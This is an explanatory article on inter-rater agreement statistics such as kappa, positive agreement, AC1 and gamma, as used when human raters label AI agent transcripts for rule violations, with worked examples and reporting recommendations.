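Kappa estimates are less precise when positive items are rare. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) reports simulations with two raters, 200 items and the same accuracy throughout. The standard error of kappa was 0.04 when half the items were positive and 0.18 when 1% were. The paper also cites a case with 100 items in which changing a single rating lowered kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens if both raters flag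 the same two items and then one withdraws a flag.

### How prevalence changes kappa

Kappa depends on how common violations are, even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose each rater flags 80% of the transcripts that contain a violation (a sensitivity of 0.8) and clears 99% of those that don't (a specificity of 0.99), and the two make their errors independently. If $p$ is the prevalence, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, each rater flags a share $q = ps + (1-p)(1-c)$ of transcripts, and

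$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)(s+c-1)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

| Transcripts with a violation | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

At 1% prevalence, 10 of every 1,000 transcripts contain a violation. Each rater flags eight of those on average, plus about 10 of the 990 clean ones. The raters usually agree on the correct flags but almost never on the false alarms, so most of the transcripts one rater flags are ones the other rater didn't flag. At 50% prevalence, each rater flags 400 transcripts correctly and only five by mistake.

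Positive agreement falls at low prevalence for the same reason, so it doesn't measure the raters' accuracy independently of the material either. It is still useful because it estimates what share of one rater's flags a second rater would confirm, which is only about a third at 1% prevalence.

Erdmann and colleagues show the size of the effect with a study in which four physicians examined 24 patients for signs of chest disease. Kappa for one sign was 0.50, which is what physicians with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.93 would get if 10% of patients had the sign. If only 1% had it, physicians with the same accuracy would get a kappa of 0.10.

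When violations are rare, kappa also changes little with the share of them that raters miss. With a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, kappa is 0.14. If raters miss 15% of violations instead of 5%, kappa falls only to 0.12. If they still miss 5% but raise false alarms on 3% of clean transcripts instead of 5%, kappa rises to 0.22.

Erdmann and colleagues argue that kappa makes more sense as a measure of reliability than as agreement corrected for chance. In this interpretation, kappa is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between the items. If almost every transcript is clean, the transcripts differ little, so even a few errors make up much of the variation in labels. The resulting low kappa correctly describes how well the labels separate those transcripts, but it doesn't measure how good the raters are.

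This matters when researchers compare short and long transcripts, because longer ones are more likely to contain a violation. If prevalence were 1% in a short set, 10% in a medium set and 90% in a long set, the kappas in the table would rise from 0.35 to 0.69 and then fall to 0.28, even if the raters' accuracy stayed the same. In practice, accuracy for whole-transcript verdicts would change too, because a long transcript contains more violations to notice and more harmless steps to flag by mistake.

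Positive and negative agreement can even point in opposite directions. The model from earlier, in which 1% of steps are violations and each rater notices 70% of them and raises no false alarms, gives these results:

| Steps | Transcripts each rater flags | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
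| 500 | 97.0% | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.35 |

Positive agreement rises as transcripts get longer and negative agreement falls, so reporting only one of them would give a one-sided answer to whether raters agree better about long transcripts. Positive agreement is more informative at 10 steps, where flags are rare. At 500 steps clean verdicts are rare and negative agreement is more informative, because two raters who each flagged 97% of transcripts at random would have a positive agreement of 0.97.

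A fairer comparison would use sets of transcripts with the same prevalence of violations at each length, such as half with no violations and half with exactly one. Alternatively, researchers can establish the correct labels through careful adjudication and compare each rater's sensitivity and specificity at each length. Erdmann and colleagues prefer this approach when trustworthy reference labels exist, because it separates the raters' errors from the makeup of the sample.

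### The dispute over kappa's alternatives

Feinstein and Cicchetti brought the problem to wide attention in 1990 with a pair of papers titled *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. They described two paradoxes (recounted in Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*). Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates, and it can be higher when raters differ in how often they use each label than when they match.

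The second paradox hardly matters when violations are rare. If all 10 solo flags in the running example had come from one rater, kappa would have been 0.496 instead of 0.495. To remedy the paradoxes, Feinstein and Cicchetti suggested reporting positive and negative agreement separately.

Byrt and colleagues proposed an adjustment in 1993. They calculated a prevalence index, $PI = (a-d)/N$, and a bias index, $BI = (b-c)/N$, which shows whether one rater flags more than the other. These indices connect ordinary kappa to the adjusted version:

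$$\kappa = \frac{\text{PABAK} - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

In the running example, $PI$ is −0.98 and $BI$ is 0, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9604) / (1 − 0.9604) = 0.49. Setting both indices to zero leaves PABAK, which is raw agreement on a different scale. PABAK describes a hypothetical set of transcripts in which violations are as common as clean records. Byrt and colleagues recommended reporting the two indices alongside kappa, but Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report several indices together.

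Erdmann and colleagues are more favorable to this statistic. They list it as one alternative to kappa when labels are strongly uneven, because it has a clear zero point and is less sensitive to prevalence. They don't claim that it solves the remaining problem, that it mostly reflects agreement about the most common label.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduces AC1 as a more stable coefficient. It assumes that each rater is certain about some items and tosses a fair coin for the rest. The estimated share of items on which at least one rater tossed a coin is $4\pi(1-\pi)$. The raters match by luck on half of those, so chance agreement is $\gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$.

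The estimate looks implausible when flags are rare. In the running example, it implies coin tosses on about 40 of the 1,000 transcripts, which should produce at least 20 flags. The two raters gave 20 flags in total, so under the model every flag comes from guessing and the raters are certain only about clean transcripts.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that $\gamma$ is also the *dis*agreement expected from two independent raters who flag at the same rate. For a given raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes more common, even though chance matches become more likely. In their example, two raters each label 90% of items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76, and kappa is −0.11.

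*BanTMedQA* (2026) is a collection of medical questions in Bangla. Two raters each approved 95.0% of its question-and-answer pairs and agreed on 90.4%. Kappa was −0.011 and AC1 was 0.894. If both raters had approved 95% of the pairs at random, AC1 would be 0.895 on average, so the high AC1 is not evidence that they distinguished good pairs from bad ones. The paper reports all the figures and does not claim high agreement beyond chance.

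Other researchers interpret AC1 as if it were kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in videos, reports 91% raw agreement on quality checks and an AC1 of 0.879. It calls this AC1 "substantial to near-perfect agreement", using a verbal scale that Landis and Koch created for kappa. If both raters accepted items at the same rate, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.65. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

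*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend it for small samples with uneven labels. But stability is useful only if the statistic still reflects what the raters do. When flags are rare, AC1 is stable partly because it stays near 1 even if the raters share none of them. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer, has the same weakness. It is 0.99 for the running example and 0.98 when the raters share no flags.

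*Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) makes much of this dispute unnecessary for rare events by showing that kappa approaches positive agreement as the number of items both raters clear grows. Suppose two raters flag the same five transcripts, and each also flags five that the other clears. Positive agreement is 0.50 however many transcripts they both clear. Kappa is 0.25 if they both clear another 15, 0.44 if they both clear 85, and 0.49 if they both clear 985. It keeps approaching 0.50 but never exceeds it. *F-measure* (Evans, 2025) illustrates the same convergence.

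Positive agreement equals the F1 score calculated by treating one rater's labels as predictions of the other's. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, for example, agreement between raters on the agent that rarely succeeded was 0.87 by F1 and 0.86 by kappa.

Positive agreement has the practical advantage of not requiring a count of negatives. When raters mark phrases in a long log, the number of unmarked phrases isn't well defined. When they mark steps, the number of unmarked steps depends on the logging software. If a new log format split every uneventful step in two, raw agreement would rise even though the raters had found the same violations, while positive agreement would stay the same.

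### A low kappa that rarity does not explain

Researchers can be too quick to blame a low kappa on uneven labels. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated conversations in which a user clarifies a harmless request that a chatbot may have refused. A language model wrote the user's follow-up messages. Three people from a group of 38 rated how natural each of 421 messages sounded on a four-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to natural or unnatural. At least two of the three raters judged 82.1% of the messages natural, and all three judged 2.6% unnatural, but kappa was only 0.057.

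The labels were not uneven enough for the first paradox to explain the low kappa. If three raters had ignored the messages and each answered "natural" at random 73% of the time, they would have produced a natural majority for 82% of messages and a unanimous "unnatural" for 2%, almost exactly the published results. If each rater had instead judged 90% of messages correctly and still answered "natural" 73% of the time, kappa would have been about 0.54.

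The raters had very different standards. One called 11.9% of messages natural, while at least one other called all of them natural. A rater who gives every item the same label always has a kappa of 0 with a second rater, because that rater's labels don't distinguish between items. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) also reports this for some of its labels.

Zheng and colleagues note that only 14.2% of the disagreements involved the two ends of the scale, and they reasonably attribute the low kappa to the question's subjectivity. The ratings still support the broad claim that most people find most of the messages natural, but they don't reliably identify the unnatural ones, which is what a rater looking for violations has to do. A high percentage from a majority vote can therefore look reassuring even when the individual labels contain little information.

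### Crediting near matches

Agreement on where something went wrong needs different statistics, because two raters may mark the same event slightly differently. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, notes that marking segments of text creates an alignment problem. Before counting matches, a researcher has to decide which of the two raters' marks correspond to each other.

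When each rater names a single step, the simplest solution is a tolerance, which counts two answers as agreeing if they are within a set number of steps of each other. *SIRCA* (2026) counts an automated method as correct if its answer is within one step of the human label, and the same rule works for two raters. A wider tolerance always produces at least as many matches, so some of the increase in agreement is automatic. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a human reader with each automated judge on the exact step, within one step and within three steps.

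A fixed tolerance is also more generous to short transcripts. If two raters choose steps at random from an $n$-step run, the probability that they land within $t$ steps of each other is

$$\frac{(2t+1)n - t(t+1)}{n^2}$$

Two raters who each picked a step at random would land within five steps of each other 34% of the time in a 29-step run and 7% of the time in a 156-step run. A study that used this tolerance at both lengths could therefore find lower agreement on long runs only because chance matches are rarer there. Even in *LongRCA Bench*, where the tolerance raised agreement from 40.3% to 50.3%, chance could account for about four of the ten points. Researchers can subtract chance agreement as they do for kappa.

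Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the raters' disagreements affected the ranking of automated methods, which for many studies matters more than the agreement figure. They repeatedly chose one rater's answer at random for each of 294 runs and scored six methods against the chosen answers. In every draw, the same method was best at identifying the exact step where a run went wrong. Labels that are too inconsistent to locate the error in a single run can still support a comparison of methods.

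When raters mark passages of varying length, the agreement measure needs to account for where each passage starts and ends. In the travel-planning run, for example, the agent's mistake spans steps 73 to 77. If one rater marks all five steps and the other marks only 75 to 77, exact matching counts this as a complete disagreement, although both found the same error.

Unitizing alpha, a version of Krippendorff's alpha, deals with this by treating the transcript as a continuous line. In its original form, the penalty for two overlapping passages is the squared distance between their starting points plus the squared distance between their endpoints. Here the starting points are 2 apart and the endpoints match, so the penalty is 2² + 0² = 4. If a passage lies entirely within a stretch the other rater left unmarked, the penalty is its squared length. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the observed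 penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

The squared lengths can cause trouble in rule checking because missing a violation that occupies a single step adds a penalty of only 1, less than the penalty of 4 for disagreeing about where a longer passage begins. Overlooking a one-line deletion of a protected file would hardly affect the result. Researchers also have to choose whether to measure length in steps or characters. If they use characters, a mark on a long tool output can outweigh all the others.

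Gamma, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, comes closer to counting events. It pairs the two raters' marks so that the total penalty is as low as possible, and it can leave marks unpaired for a fixed penalty each. The penalty for a difference in position depends on the length of the passages. In the travel-planning case, the endpoints differ by two steps in total and the passages have a combined length of eight, so the penalty is (2/8)² = 1/16 of that for an unpaired mark. Pairing a mark at step 20 with one at steps 73 to 77 would add a much larger penalty than leaving both unpaired, so the two would count as separate findings.

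Gamma can also add a penalty when the raters give paired passages different labels, such as two different clauses. Like alpha, it then compares the total penalty with what random marks would produce. It suits long transcripts better than unitizing alpha when the main question is whether raters found the same violations. But the result depends on the penalty for an unpaired mark and the weight given to differing labels, so a study has to state both.

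### Reading more of the suspicious transcripts

Random sampling is inefficient for studying rare violations because raters spend nearly all their time on clean transcripts. Researchers therefore often use enriched sampling, in which they include more transcripts that are likely to contain violations. Erdmann and colleagues warn that this biases kappa and criticize several papers that recommend balanced samples. Researchers can correct the bias if they know each transcript's chance of selection.

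Suppose a team has 100,000 transcripts, and an automated screen marks 2,000 as suspicious. Two raters read 500 from the suspicious group and 500 from the rest. Each transcript they read from the suspicious group represents four, and each from the rest represents 196. Multiplying the counts by these weights reconstructs the table for the full collection:

| Group | Both flagged | Only A | Only B | Neither |
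|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious (500 read, weight 4) | 150 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Rest (500 read, weight 196) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 495 |
| Weighted total | 796 | 592 | 592 | 98,020 |

Kappa would be 0.68 and positive agreement 0.74 without the weights, but both are 0.57 with them. The team should also calculate chance agreement from the weighted totals, because otherwise kappa would mix two populations.

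Weighting can't make up for reading too few ordinary transcripts. Both raters flagged only one transcript in the second group, and it represents 196 transcripts. Without that shared flag, positive agreement would be 0.50, and with one more it would be 0.63. The standard error is about 0.10, hardly better than the 0.11 expected from 1,000 transcripts chosen at random. If the raters instead read 200 suspicious transcripts and 800 others, the standard error would be about 0.08.

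The enriched sample also gives the team far more disagreements to investigate. Its 500 suspicious transcripts alone include 250 with at least one flag, compared with about 20 in a random sample of 1,000.

Weights also correct only for the selection the team knows about. If someone picks especially clear violations by hand, raters will agree about them more than they would about typical ones, and no weight can correct for that. Raters may become more alert when a batch contains many violations, as the image-sorting experiments suggest, so their agreement on that batch may not match their agreement in ordinary work.

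Partial verification bias, a related problem, affects estimates of sensitivity. It arises in studies of medical tests when only some patients receive the reference test, and *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* lists it among the common biases in those studies. The equivalent for transcripts is to adjudicate only those that somebody flagged.

Suppose all 15 flagged transcripts in the running example do contain violations. Each rater then appears to have found 10 of 15, or 67%. But if a careful review of 100 of the 985 jointly cleared transcripts turns up one violation, there are probably about 10 among all 985, and each rater found only 10 of about 25, or 40%. An estimate based on one violation in 100 transcripts is very uncertain, but without any review, the violations both raters missed would not be counted at all.

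### What to report for each rating task

*LocalLSTC* (2026) is a good model for reporting agreement. Two people labeled control failures in 185 runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. For each label, the paper gives the share of runs each person marked, raw agreement, F1 and kappa, which is enough to rebuild the full two-by-two table. For the label "Assess," kappa was 0.615. The first rater marked 41 runs and the second marked 57, with 35 in common, so the first alone marked 6 and the second alone marked 22. This imbalance suggests that one rater was stricter or more thorough, which is not visible from kappa alone.

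| Rating task | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verdict on a whole transcript | All four counts, positive and negative agreement, and kappa, separately for each range of lengths |
| Verdict on each clause or step | The same figures for each clause, plus the number of transcripts the steps came from |
| Naming one decisive step | Exact matches, matches at several tolerances with the chance rate for each, the typical gap between answers, and run length |
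| Marking every violation | Shared and solo findings, the rule for matching them, and positive agreement; gamma as well if the boundaries matter |
| Score on a scale | Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales or weighted kappa, plus each rater's distribution of scores |

Every agreement statistic needs a confidence interval, and for steps or clauses the interval has to allow for judgments from the same transcript being related. A rater who misunderstands one user's request may mislabel 20 steps as a result, so treating 100,000 steps from 200 transcripts as 100,000 independent judgments would make the interval far too narrow. One way to account for this is to draw whole transcripts at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

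Many clauses will have too few flags for a useful statistic of their own. If two raters flag a clause three times between them, the counts are more informative than a kappa. Researchers can pool shared and solo flags across clauses to calculate overall positive agreement, as long as they also publish the counts for each clause. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether one frequently broken and easily recognized rule accounts for most of the agreement.
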